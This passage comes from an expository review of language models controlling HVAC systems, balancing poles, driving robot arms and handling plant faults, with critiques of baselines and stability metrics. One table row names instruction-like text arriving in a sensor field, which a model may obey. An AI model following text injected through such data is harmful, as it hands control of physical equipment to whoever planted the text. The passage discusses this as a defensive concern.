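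In the trial, GPT-4 chose a setpoint for each unit, or turned it off, every two hours during the working day. The researchers chose this interval because the room temperature changed slowly. They asked GPT-4 ten times for each decision and used the most frequent answer. A person then checked the settings and entered them by hand. The trial ran from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March 2024, about five and a half weeks. The baseline was a fixed setpoint of 23 °C with the units in automatic mode, which allows both heating and cooling.

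| Control | Electricity per day | Discomfort score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 23 °C, automatic mode | 82.40 kWh | 1.180 |
| GPT-4 | 42.92 kWh | 0.869 |
| GPT-4 with a description of the office map | 53.58 kWh | 0.874 |

Sawada and colleagues calculated the discomfort score from ratings between −3 (cold) and +3 (hot). With GPT-4 alone in control, electricity use was 47.9% lower than the baseline and the discomfort score was 26.4% lower.

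### What the Yokohama comparison leaves open

Mild weather probably doesn't explain the saving. The difference between GPT-4 and the baseline grew from 39 to almost 50 kWh a day when the researchers adjusted for outdoor temperature and the number of people. But this adjustment relies on very few baseline days. The paper reports 13 days for GPT-4 alone and an average of 54.1 kWh a day for the whole trial. If these three conditions made up the whole trial, the averages are consistent with only about five baseline days.

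The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. In one example, GPT-4 set a unit to 20 °C and turned it off two hours later, once people reported being comfortable. Someone could do much the same without a language model by lowering the fixed setpoint to 21 °C and turning units off when the room is warm enough. The baseline may also have wasted energy regardless of its setpoint. Its seven units were in automatic mode and shared one open room, so one could have been cooling a sunny corner while another was heating by the door. A second baseline with a lower setpoint and heating only would have shown how much of the saving depended on GPT-4.

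The comfort result is also limited, because the discomfort score counts only areas where someone sent feedback. Leaving an area cold would have saved electricity without worsening the score if nobody there responded. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 without the office map could turn off a unit while people were working nearby, because it only knew about people who sent feedback. With the map, it kept such areas heated, which may explain part of the higher electricity use. The participants also worked in the lead author's department at Mitsubishi Electric. If they knew which controller was running, that could have influenced their ratings.

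Five decisions a day are too few for the setpoints to chatter. The paper shows temperatures and settings for three example days, and the researchers describe the temperature as smoother on the two days with GPT-4. They don't report how often the compressors started with either GPT-4 or the baseline.

Compressor starts would have been worth counting because GPT-4's answers to the same prompt varied by about 2 °C. In automatic mode, a unit starts heating or cooling once the room has been 1.5 °C away from the setpoint for three minutes, so a random 2 °C change in the setpoint could start a unit in a room where nothing had changed. Taking the most frequent of ten answers makes this less likely but requires ten times as many calls.

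The researchers later found a cheaper remedy. They gave the recorded data to newer models and asked them to justify each setpoint using the sensor readings and feedback. A single answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 was then within 0.5 °C of the average of ten ordinary answers more than 90% of the time. This makes the answers more consistent, though not necessarily better. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still tended to give inconsistent answers about whether a unit should be on or off. These models are now old, and current ones may be steadier.

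### How rare real buildings are

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). Only four (6%) included a short trial in a real building, and none reported sustained use. The review classed no studies as ready for industry to adopt now, three as near-term (the idea works but needs more field tests), and the other 63 as research only.

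Of the fifteen studies about control, twelve used only simulation and one used past data from a real building. The other two both describe the Yokohama office, so this literature's evidence from live control comes from one room in one winter.

Neubauer and colleagues conclude that language models are currently more useful for interpreting documents and supporting operators than for controlling equipment on their own. For control, they consider the most credible next step to be a language model that recommends setpoints, which a physics-based model must approve before anything changes. Their review covers work published up to March 2026 and excludes preprints, so it lags behind the newest systems. The more recent studies below are also simulations, so they do little to change these conclusions.

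### Setpoints for a simulated office

*ThermoLLM* gives the model more information than most controllers in earlier sections had. Every 15 minutes, OpenAI's GPT Sol-6 receives a prompt that describes how the zones, sensors and equipment are connected and lists the temperatures, setpoints, occupancy and power use from the last ten steps. If the fallback rule has replaced an answer, the prompt includes both the model's proposal and the setpoints the software applied instead.

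The model's input therefore accurately records its last command and shows whether a room is still warming from the previous change. But the researchers didn't test a version without this history, so the history's effect on stability is unknown.

Researchers tested the ThermoLLM controller in simulations of Chicago, New York and Arizona, for one week in January and one in June at each location. They measured total energy use and the share of occupied time that was too warm or too cool according to a standard comfort formula. With the two measures weighted equally, ThermoLLM ranked first in all six cases.

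ThermoLLM's advantage depends on the baseline and the season. In Chicago in January, comfort was outside the acceptable range 5.4% of the time with ThermoLLM and 62% of the time with a fixed rule, which kept the building close to the cool edge of the range. The fixed rule also used the most energy, probably because it changed its setpoints only with the season and kept heating empty rooms. An ordinary schedule that turns the heating down at night would have been a stronger baseline. In June, the fixed rule had slightly fewer comfort violations than ThermoLLM in all three places, though it used more energy.

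The closest competitor was DARLIN, a system that Ko and Jain published in 2025. DARLIN searches a library of 5,092 research papers, then uses a language model to summarise the relevant passages and choose setpoints based on the summary and the state of the building. It originally made a decision every 30 minutes. For the comparison, it made one every 15 minutes and used the same language model as ThermoLLM. Each controller ran one of the test weeks, in Arizona in June, five times.

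| | DARLIN | ThermoLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in one week | 335.0 ± 35.6 kWh | 304.8 ± 0.3 kWh |
| Time outside the comfort range | 11.8 ± 2.1% | 9.1 ± 0.4% |
| Time per request | 6.2 s | 4.1 s |
| Decisions by the fallback rule | 0.12% | 0.07% |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the five runs. For DARLIN's energy use, the standard deviation was about 11% of the mean, even though the building, weather and model settings stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to the literature summaries, which differ from run to run and lead to different setpoints. This variation makes DARLIN's results in the other five cases less certain, since the paper gives no standard deviations for them. A different run might have narrowed or widened the gap.

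ThermoLLM's nearly identical totals suggest that its results are repeatable, but they don't show whether its setpoints were steady within each run. A controller that raised and lowered its setpoints in the same pattern every week would also produce nearly identical totals. The validator checks that each setpoint is within the permitted range and that the heating setpoint is below the cooling setpoint. It doesn't limit how far a setpoint can move in one step, so the heating setpoint could in principle jump from 12 to 23 °C.

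### Moving the dampers directly

Shioda and colleagues gave the model the more demanding task of setting four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the cooling valve and the fan speed every five minutes in a simulated four-zone office in Tokyo. This is much closer to direct control, because the model replaces the PI controllers and reset rules.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and a much smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, over five summer days. The baseline combined proportional-integral (PI) loops with reset rules adapted from Guideline 36, a standard for efficient building control. They also trained a controller by reinforcement learning on 10,000 simulated days.

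| Controller | Electricity compared with the rules | Time at 25 to 27 °C | Time at or below 1,000 ppm CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline 36 rules | – | 90.1% | 97.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | −4.5% | 97.6% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5 (first of three runs) | −6.9% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b before fine-tuning | +5.6% | 83.0% | 88.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b after fine-tuning | +6.3% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5 did well for a model with no training on this building, but some of its electricity savings may come from weaker ventilation. It brought in about 8% less outdoor air than the rule-based controller, and cooling hot, humid air takes energy. GPT-5's prompt allowed this by setting a CO2 target of 1,000 ppm and an upper limit of 1,050 ppm, while the rule-based controller's target was 950 ppm. The controller trained by reinforcement learning saved less electricity than GPT-5 but brought in more outdoor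 air than the rule-based controller.

The researchers then tried to improve gpt-oss-20b by fine-tuning it on simulated outcomes. For each of 30 saved situations, the model proposed 16 sets of commands at a time. The simulator applied each set for five minutes, ran the building under the reinforcement-learning controller until evening, and added up the rewards for comfort, air quality and low power use. Training made the model more likely to propose commands with higher totals. The model was no better after 200 training steps and 52 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

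A separate test suggests why. The researchers started the simulator twice from the same situation, with one actuator set higher in the second run, and asked the models to predict temperature and CO2 five minutes later. Without reasoning first, gpt-oss-20b almost never predicted the direction of the difference correctly, often because it gave the same number for both runs. With reasoning, it was right about half the time. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect. The fine-tuned model wrote in its reasoning, "But we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay." A score for the whole day shows which commands worked out better, but not what each damper does.

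This study comes closest to reporting instability. The researchers describe large changes in gpt-oss-20b's commands for the dampers, valve and fan on a representative day, and a steadier fan command from GPT-5. But their main results don't include how far or how often the actuators moved, and the fine-tuning reward didn't penalize movement. The software kept the language models' commands within the actuators' limits but didn't restrict the size of each change, whereas the PI controllers for the zone dampers could move them by at most 10 percentage points per step.

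### Choosing between controllers

A language model can also cause chattering even if it never sets a temperature or valve position itself. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, by Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, four controllers trained by reinforcement learning each propose a command for a simulated house. Every five minutes, the language model picks one command or blends two, for example 70% of one and 30% of another. If its answer is invalid twice in a row, the software uses PPO, the best of the four controllers.

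Over ten simulated days, picking with GPT-4.1 earned 5.1% more reward than PPO alone, and blending with GPT-4.1 earned 3.4% more. With two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both methods did worse than PPO alone.

The prompt lists the immediate reward each proposed command would earn. The paper doesn't compare GPT-4.1 with a simple rule that always picks the command with the highest listed reward, so we can't tell whether the model used the price and setpoint forecasts to plan ahead or mostly chose the largest number.

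The heat pump can switch back and forth if the model always picks the controller with the highest expected reward. Suppose one controller proposes 60% heating with an expected reward of 0.81 and another proposes 10% with an expected reward of 0.80. The temperature readings in the simulation are slightly noisy, so five minutes later the second controller may have the higher expected reward. The command would then drop from 60% to 10%, and it might jump back at the next step, even though both controllers' proposals have stayed steady. With 288 decisions a day, the model could change controllers up to 287 times.

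Hysteresis would help here, as it does in a thermostat. The model would keep the current controller unless another was better by a clear margin. But nothing carries over between calls and the prompt omits the previous choice, so the model has no information about which controller is active. Blending can smooth the jumps if the weights change gradually, though nothing in the study requires this. Demirel and colleagues don't report how often the model changed controllers or how often the heat pump started.

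### What averages of energy and comfort hide

None of these papers gives a count of setpoint changes or compressor starts in its main results.

| Study | What the model chooses | Main measures | Evidence about switching or oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | setpoints every 2 hours | electricity, comfort ratings | graphs of three days |
| ThermoLLM, including the DARLIN rerun | setpoints every 15 minutes | energy, calculated comfort | none |
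| Shioda and colleagues | dampers, valve and fan every 5 minutes | electricity, temperature, CO2 | description of one day |
| Demirel and colleagues | a controller or blend every 5 minutes | combined reward for comfort and cost | none |

The equipment may not have chattered, since a large room smooths out brief changes and a model with a good history may keep its setpoints steady. But the usual measures would be much the same either way. A compressor that has to run half the time starts 1.5 times an hour if it runs for 20 minutes and is off for 20, and 15 times an hour if it runs for two minutes and is off for two. In a simple simulation, both patterns use the same energy, and the faster switching scores better on comfort, as it did with the single-threshold oven.

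Frequent starts make a heat pump less efficient, which would raise the electricity bill in a field trial. A simulation includes this loss only if its designers model it. In the heat-pump study, the cost term in the reward depends only on the electricity price and the size of the command, so it adds no penalty for stopping and restarting.

Comfort percentages can also miss instability. In the Tokyo simulation, a zone that swings between 25.1 and 26.9 °C all day scores 100%, the same as one that stays at 26 °C. The swing could be a limit cycle in which the dampers and valve move constantly.

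The ThermoLLM software already records the setpoints at every step, so a short script could calculate how often they changed, by how much, and how often they reversed direction.

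## Balancing a pole and moving a robot arm

A pole standing on its end is unstable, meaning that a small error keeps growing until the pole falls, unless a controller corrects it in time. By contrast, an oven that gets no command cools towards room temperature, and an office whose setpoint arrives late drifts by a degree or so.

### How long a falling pole can wait

While the angle is small, a pole's lean grows roughly as e^(t/T), where t is the time without a correction and T is the growth time, which depends on the pole's length. This follows from the equations of an inverted pendulum, which the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows have one exponentially growing solution near the upright position.

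For a uniform pole about 1.3 metres long, T is 0.3 seconds. During a one-second delay, its lean grows by a factor of e^(1/0.3), or about 28, so a 1° lean becomes 28°. A pole that starts at rest falls more slowly at first and reaches about 14°, which is still a lot to recover from.

Each extra minute of delay in the thermostat example added 1 °C to the temperature swing, whereas every extra 0.3 seconds with this pole multiplies the lean by 2.7. GPT-4o took 4.3 seconds per decision on the laboratory heater. At that pace, the formula gives a factor of more than a million, which means the pole would fall long before the next decision.

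*Virtual stick balancing*, a study of how people balance, gives the longest delay that a PD controller (a PID controller without the accumulated sum) can tolerate. The limit is √(4L/3g), where L is the pole's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. That equals 1.41 times T, or 0.42 seconds for the 1.3-metre pole. It is 0.37 seconds for a one-metre pole and 0.14 seconds for a 15 cm pencil. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* reports that people balance sticks with a nerve delay of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds, which helps explain why a broomstick is much easier to balance than a pencil.

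A controller that predicts where the pole will be can in principle exceed this limit, but any error in its estimate of the lean also grows exponentially during the delay.

### A perfect score after nine hours

The usual test is CartPole, a simulation in which a cart on a track carries a one-metre pole on a hinge. At each step, which lasts 0.02 seconds, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. An attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12°, when the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre, or after 500 steps (ten seconds of simulated time). The score is the number of steps the attempt lasts.

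In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), the language model GLM-5.3 chose every push itself and got a perfect score, keeping a simulated pole up for all 500 steps. On a real cart, the pole would have fallen before the first answer arrived, but the simulation paused while the model chose each push. The pauses averaged about 68 seconds and totaled 9.4 hours.

The result comes from a single attempt, but it shows that GLM-5.3 can work out suitable pushes when it has unlimited time. We can't learn much about wear from it. CartPole has no command for "don't push", so the cart has to keep switching between left and right. The score doesn't penalise switching, so a controller that would ruin a real motor can still score 500.

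*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models play six kinds of computer game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, when the game pauses for each answer and when it keeps running. In the running games, a model's previous command stays in force while it works on its next answer, as it did on the laboratory heaters. With the games paused, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of options without writing any text, in five of the six. With the games running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per answer and Jev about half a second.

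Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, measured median response times of 0.10 to 0.32 seconds for several fast decision models, all below the 0.37-second limit for balancing a real one-metre pole. However, each command stays in force until the next one arrives, which adds about half a response time to the delay on average. A model that takes 0.32 seconds therefore has a total delay of about 0.48 seconds, which is too long to balance the pole. For a model that takes 0.10 seconds, the total is about 0.16 seconds, which would be short enough if its commands were right.

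Chen and colleagues also built a real-time mode for simulations that include driving and a small drone. For every decision, this mode advances the simulation by the model's median response time. This is more realistic than pausing the simulation while the model responds, but it leaves out unusually slow answers, and one slow answer can be enough to lose control of an unstable system.

Part of the problem is that developers train most models in environments that pause while the model reasons. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the games Frogger and Snake. They measured time in tokens, and at the fastest setting the game advanced every 50 tokens. A version trained on paused games lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. They trained another version on games that kept running, gradually increasing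 the speed and giving it new observations while it was still reasoning. Its reward fell by only 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on a new one between the slowest and fastest settings. Even the fastest setting would be slow for CartPole, because a model that produces 200 tokens per second takes a quarter of a second to produce 50, and the pole would move through 12 steps in that time.

Pan and colleagues found it better to use the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, between games. It analyzed Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev. After two rounds of this process, Jev's average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19.

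### Writing the controller in advance

A language model can also finish its work before each attempt to balance the pole. In *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2025) asked models to write a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands and runs without the model. After each trial, the model receives the score and a sample of the recorded readings and commands, and revises its program.

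CartPole is so well known that a model might repeat a solution from its training data. One version of the task made this harder by changing the numbers that stand for left and right. A second version also rescaled all the readings to between −50 and 50. Each model had ten runs of 100 revision rounds on each version.

| Model | Version 1: first program | Version 1: best program | Version 2: first program | Version 2: best program |
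|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 344 | 500 | 246 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43 | 425 | 18 | 500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 484 | 71 | 496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 13 | 496 | 19 | 472 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 9 | 430 | 42 | 415 |

These are average scores over the ten runs. Most of the first programs were poor. Mistral Large's averaged 9, about what a program would score by always pushing the same way. With revision, GPT-oss reached 500 in all 20 of its runs. Qwen2.5 reached it in 17, and its other three runs peaked at 67, 276 and 410.

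In one of Qwen2.5's runs, the first program had sensible rules for the pole's angle, its speed and the position of the cart, but they were ordered so that only the angle rules ever took effect, and it scored about 50. Over the next three rounds the score rose to 116, 297 and 500, as the model gave priority to how fast the pole was turning and used the angle second. The angle alone isn't enough to choose the right push, because a pole that leans right but is already swinging back needs a different push from one that is still falling.

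On a related task, swinging up a pendulum, performance collapsed when the researchers removed all information about earlier attempts. It fell moderately when they removed only the recorded readings and commands. Providing 20 recorded steps worked better than providing 5, 50 or 100. Performance also improved when the prompt explained which way positive and negative commands turn the pendulum.

The method did worse on a harder pole task with an adjustable force. After up to 500 rounds, Qwen2.5 averaged 830 out of a possible 1,000 and GPT-oss averaged 739, compared with about 950 for modern reinforcement learning.

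Older studies followed the same pattern. In *Code as Policies* (2022), a model wrote a working CartPole controller without any trials, but the prompt told it to use PD control, so a person had already made the main design decision. In *LangProp* (2024), the first program scored 9.9, and revisions produced a PID controller that scored 500.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten more recent models on 27 simulated tasks, from CartPole and walking robots to blackjack. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs scored 0.204 and programs written by Claude Opus 5 scored 0.728. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored 0.656, but it had only one training run per task, so this gap is uncertain. Two decision models that chose every action themselves scored only 0.239 and 0.192. The better of the two needed 74 hours on a graphics card for the whole set of tests, while the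 Claude programs took 96 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Changing a program's structure improved it in roughly a third of attempts, about as often as changing only its numbers. But a successful structural change typically brought 9.3% of a run's total gain, compared with 1.4% for a successful change to the numbers alone. Qwen2.5's reordering of the rules was a structural change.

Both studies used simulations in which the program gets its readings immediately. On a real cart, the camera and motor add delay, so a program that scores 500 in CartPole would still need testing on the hardware.

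### Motion as tokens

Robot arms need commands many times a second. The models that control them are often language models with extra training, called vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into movements.

Early language models for robot control wrote movements as tokens. Google's RT-2 (2023) and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divide the range of each dimension of movement into 256 steps and choose one of them. If one dimension covers hand movements from 5 cm left to 5 cm right, each step is 0.39 mm and the rounding error is at most 0.2 mm, which is fine enough for most household tasks. If the dimension instead covers a joint that turns through 180°, each step is 0.7°, which moves the end of a 60 cm arm by about 7 mm. Steps that coarse would make it hard for the arm to plug in a cable.

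Generating commands as tokens is also slow, because the model produces tokens one at a time and each command needs several. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that even a version of OpenVLA optimised for speed took at least 321 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics processor. The robots in the study expect a command every 20 milliseconds.

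Many newer models generate continuous motion instead. With a method called flow matching, the model starts with random numbers for a whole series of commands and shifts them towards a plausible movement in a few passes, often five or ten. The commands are not limited to fixed steps, so coarseness is not a problem for these models, but delay still is.

### Pauses and jerks

A model that can't output a command every 20 milliseconds can output a batch of commands at once, which engineers call action chunking. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model produces 50 commands per batch, enough for one second of movement. The robot typically carries out the first 25 before switching to a newer batch.

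That means the arm moves for half a second based on an old camera image, which would be too long for our pole. The arms in this study can tolerate the delay because they use position control. The model sets target positions for the joints, and conventional controllers move the joints there and hold them. If the next command is late, the arm stays where it is.

The simplest way to join two batches is for the arm to stop and wait for the next one. π0.5 takes 76 milliseconds to produce a batch on a desktop graphics card, and the network adds 10 to 20. The arm therefore pauses for about 0.09 seconds after every 0.5 seconds of movement, or 15% of the time. If the model ran in a distant data centre and this added another 200 milliseconds, the arm would be still 37% of the time.

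The software can avoid these pauses by computing the next batch while the arm is still moving, but then the batches may not fit together. Suppose the old batch takes the hand over an obstacle and the new one, based on a later image, takes it underneath. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that both paths can be valid, and that the arm jerks because it switches between them. Averaging the two doesn't solve this, because the averaged path may go straight into the obstacle.

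### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's remedy, real-time chunking, makes each new batch continue the old one. If the arm will carry out six more commands from the old batch while the model computes the new one, the software fixes those six as the beginning of the new batch, and the model fills in the rest to match. The later commands in the old batch also influence the new one, with less influence the later they come, so the arm can still react to what the camera shows. The software estimates the next delay cautiously, assuming it will be as long as the longest of the last ten.

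The researchers tested this on two-armed robots with six tasks, including folding laundry, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. They ran 480 trials, totaling 28 hours of robot time, and added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay in some of them.

| Method | No added delay | 100 or 200 ms added |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | visible pauses | steadily slower progress |
| Average overlapping batches | ran | oscillated until the protective stop cut in |
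| Real-time chunking | fastest average progress | no measurable slowdown |

The protective stops are a clear case of delay making a robot oscillate. Even with the pauses subtracted, the robots finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking than with stop-and-wait, which suggests that they made fewer mistakes. Real-time chunking's advantage in average progress was statistically significant only with added delay.

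Making the batches match in real-time chunking raises the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removed this extra work by training the model to continue from a given set of commands. With a newer model, the total delay was 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original method. The two versions performed about equally well when real robots built boxes and made espresso. In simulation, the trained version did better once the delay reached two steps.

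*Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) refines the trained version by letting the old batch influence more of the new one. In simulations with long delays, one setting reduced jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) by 9.6%. A milder setting solved 80.9% of tasks, compared with 81.5% before the refinement.

### Faster robot models

*When One Step Is Enough* (2026) reduces the delay itself by cutting flow matching to a single pass, which made several robot models 1.6 to 4.8 times faster. Movements did not become consistently rougher, and they became slightly smoother for models with more than a billion parameters.

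Small delays can make a robot harder to control even without a language model. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small neural network controlled a robot ten times a second and moved it smoothly. When the researchers raised the network's inference time from 5 to 60 milliseconds, the robot jittered and performed much worse.

Models now vary widely in speed. The model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) takes about 0.28 seconds to produce 30 commands on an older desktop graphics card, and the researchers ran it without real-time chunking. The model in *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) takes 6.9 milliseconds per prediction on a data-centre chip, which would allow about 145 predictions a second. The 6.9 milliseconds covers only the model. On the mobile robots in the real-time chunking study, the network, image processing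 and other software added about 42 milliseconds, so with a model this fast, most of the delay would come from the rest of the system.

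## Broken sensors and unusual readings

Most of the controllers described so far received correct readings. A controller that runs for months will also receive wrong ones, because wires come loose, batteries run down and valves stick. Engineers try to list such cases in advance and write a response to each. A language model receives an unusual reading as more text in its prompt, and its response is harder to predict.

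### Eight odd inputs

| Input | What a well-designed conventional controller does | What could mislead a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | holds the last command briefly, then moves to the fail-safe state | it may invent a plausible value |
| Stale reading | compares the reading's age with a limit | without a time stamp, the reading looks current |
| Stuck sensor | raises an alarm if the reading stays flat while the heater runs | a flat reading looks like good control |
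| Impossible value | rejects values outside a range, or that change too fast | it may find an excuse for the value |
| Wrong unit | often nothing, if the number is within the permitted range | the number may look normal |
| Two sensors that disagree | uses the middle value of three, or works out which sensor is faulty | it may prefer the source that is easier to read |
| Actuator that does not respond | compares the command with the measured position or power | a list of past commands looks like a list of what happened |
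| Text that reads like an instruction | fails to convert it to a number and treats the value as missing | it may obey the text |

The conventional protections exist only if someone has programmed them. Many programs store a missing reading as "not a number", and any test of whether that value is above or below a threshold is false. In a simple thermostat program, this means that neither the test for turning the heater on nor the test for turning it off succeeds. The program then repeats its last command, so a heater that was on when the sensor failed stays on.

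A wrong unit can also get past ordinary checks. If a thermostat set to 68 °F starts receiving Celsius readings, a comfortable room registers as 20 °F. An unheated room could be that cold in winter, so a range check accepts the reading and the heater keeps running. A stuck sensor is harder to detect than a stale reading, such as the seven-hour-old one in the London culture room, because the sensor keeps sending the same wrong value with a new time stamp.

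No published experiment seems to have deliberately given a language model controlling equipment a missing value, a wrong unit or conflicting readings from two sensors. The greenhouse's failed database query came closest to a test of missing data, but it was an accident. The study described next included a sensor fault of an unspecified kind, which may have been a stuck sensor.

### Five faults in a mixing module

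Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested language models on a simulated mixing module, a small plant that fills three tanks with liquid and then empties them one after another into a fourth. It has on-off valves, a main pump and a bypass pump. The controller works in several steps:

1. A monitoring program, which is ordinary software, detects a fault and names it.
2. A planning agent, which is a language model, chooses the next operating state, such as filling the second tank. It can also choose a route through the bypass.
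3. An action agent, also a language model, lists the valves and pumps to switch on for that state.
4. A simulation tries out the list, and a validator with fixed rules accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the agents try again with the reasons added to their prompts.
5. If the agents find no acceptable answer in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

The agents get information about the plant from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as an operating state and the valves it needs. Before each decision, the software looks up the relevant part of the graph and adds it to the prompt. The planning agent receives the possible states and the conditions for moving between them, and the action agent receives the actuators for the chosen state.

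The researchers injected five faults and ran each one ten times with two small OpenAI models.

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Failed pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Clogged pipe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensor fault | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4.1-mini never needed a correction. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 of 60 runs, a total that seems to include ten runs without a fault. It succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs with a fault. The reported recovery rates imply that about 45 of its runs needed at least one correction, which must be nearly all the runs with a fault, so its three perfect scores depended heavily on the validator.

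In the sensor-fault runs, the monitoring program had already identified the fault for the models. The runs therefore test how a model plans once it knows that a sensor is broken, not whether it would notice a bad reading. The paper doesn't specify whether the sensor was silent, stuck or inaccurate.

A fixed table could probably have handled these faults too, since eight normal operating states and five faults give only 40 combinations. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) advise against using a language model where existing rules already cover the problem. They see its advantage in handling faults that nobody anticipated. The mixing-module study couldn't test that advantage because, as the researchers acknowledge, its simulation can only check responses to faults that someone has already modelled.

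### Leaving a pump off and starting the wrong one

When the main pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini's action agent switched on every actuator that the plan required, but 71 of its 184 activations were wrong, so its precision (the share that were correct) was 61.4%. The wrong activations included the degraded main pump. The planning agent had already allowed for the fault when it chose the operating state. According to the researchers, the action agent then interpreted the fault again and added actuators that the knowledge graph didn't permit for that state.

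GPT-4o-mini made all 895 required activations across the five faults, a recall of 100%. But recall alone is a poor measure of safety, because a controller that switched on every valve and pump in the plant would also score 100%.

If the action agent fails to start a pump, a tank stays empty and the batch stops. This usually causes only a delay, which a timer can detect, although failing to start a cooling pump could cause an emergency. Activating equipment unnecessarily can overflow a tank, wear out a damaged pump or irreversibly mix two liquids.

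The two errors also need different checks, with a list of required actuators to catch omissions and a list of permitted ones to catch unnecessary activations. Switching everything off ends an unnecessary activation but makes an omission worse. In this study the validator had to approve each set of commands, so the wrong ones should not have reached the simulated plant.

In the sensor-fault runs, the errors arose at an earlier step, planning. GPT-4o-mini's planning agent made the right choice only 64.6% of the time, often sending liquid through the bypass when the normal route still worked. The action agent then carried out these plans with 100% precision, so a check that only compares the actuators with the plan would have missed every planning mistake. Corrections rescued only about two of the six runs that needed them.

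### A clogged pipe in 2025

In an earlier study of a similar mixing module, the models mostly made the opposite error. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) simulated a clogged pipe, which required the model to increase the pump's power. They described the plant to the model in plain text, simulation code or engineering diagrams, and compared the model's commands with 15 expected actions.

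| Plant description | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: missed | GPT-4o-mini: correct | GPT-4o-mini: missed | GPT-4o-mini: wrong extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15 | 0 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulation code | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Diagrams | 14 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 1 |

All 11 missed actions concerned the pump, and the three wrong extra actions concerned valves. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2026 knowledge graph listed the actuators for each state, which left little to overlook, while the 2025 models had to infer that the pump needed more power. The ranking of the descriptions is uncertain because there were so few actions and apparently only one run per description.

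The paper is inconsistent about how much help the models had. According to the text, they had to detect the clog from the sensor values, but in the pseudocode their proposals also depend on the fault type. The pseudocode also has a dangerous fallback, which sends the model's last rejected command to the plant when the model runs out of attempts. The framework described in the paper would instead hand over to a safety system, as a real plant would require.

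### Actuators that stop responding

In their 2026 study, Vyas and colleagues also simulated a chemical reactor whose cooling valve was stuck nearly closed. Here the language model acted as a supervisory controller, choosing setpoints for the temperature, liquid level and inflow. Lowering the temperature setpoint doesn't help when the valve can't provide enough cooling, but the model can reduce the inflow so that the reaction produces less heat.

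GPT-4.1-mini found acceptable setpoints in all ten runs, after about two corrections on average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded only in the four runs that needed no correction and failed in the other six. A fixed policy took over when a model used up its attempts, so the reactor may have kept operating in the runs the researchers counted as failures.

Actuators can also fail gradually. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew small drones with damaged propellers and looked for signs of instability in the rotor speeds. A system near instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement is more like the previous one. In 247 flights, successive measurements were already more alike with 10% of a blade missing, when the drone still followed its path almost normally. They were even more alike at 15%, when the drone occasionally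 lost control.

The method needs a record of normal behaviour and a continuous series of measurements, but not a mathematical model of the drone. It can't identify the cause of the trouble. A language model that is given only the latest reading couldn't detect such a change, though separate software could calculate the indicator and add it to the prompt.

### Stale and false readings

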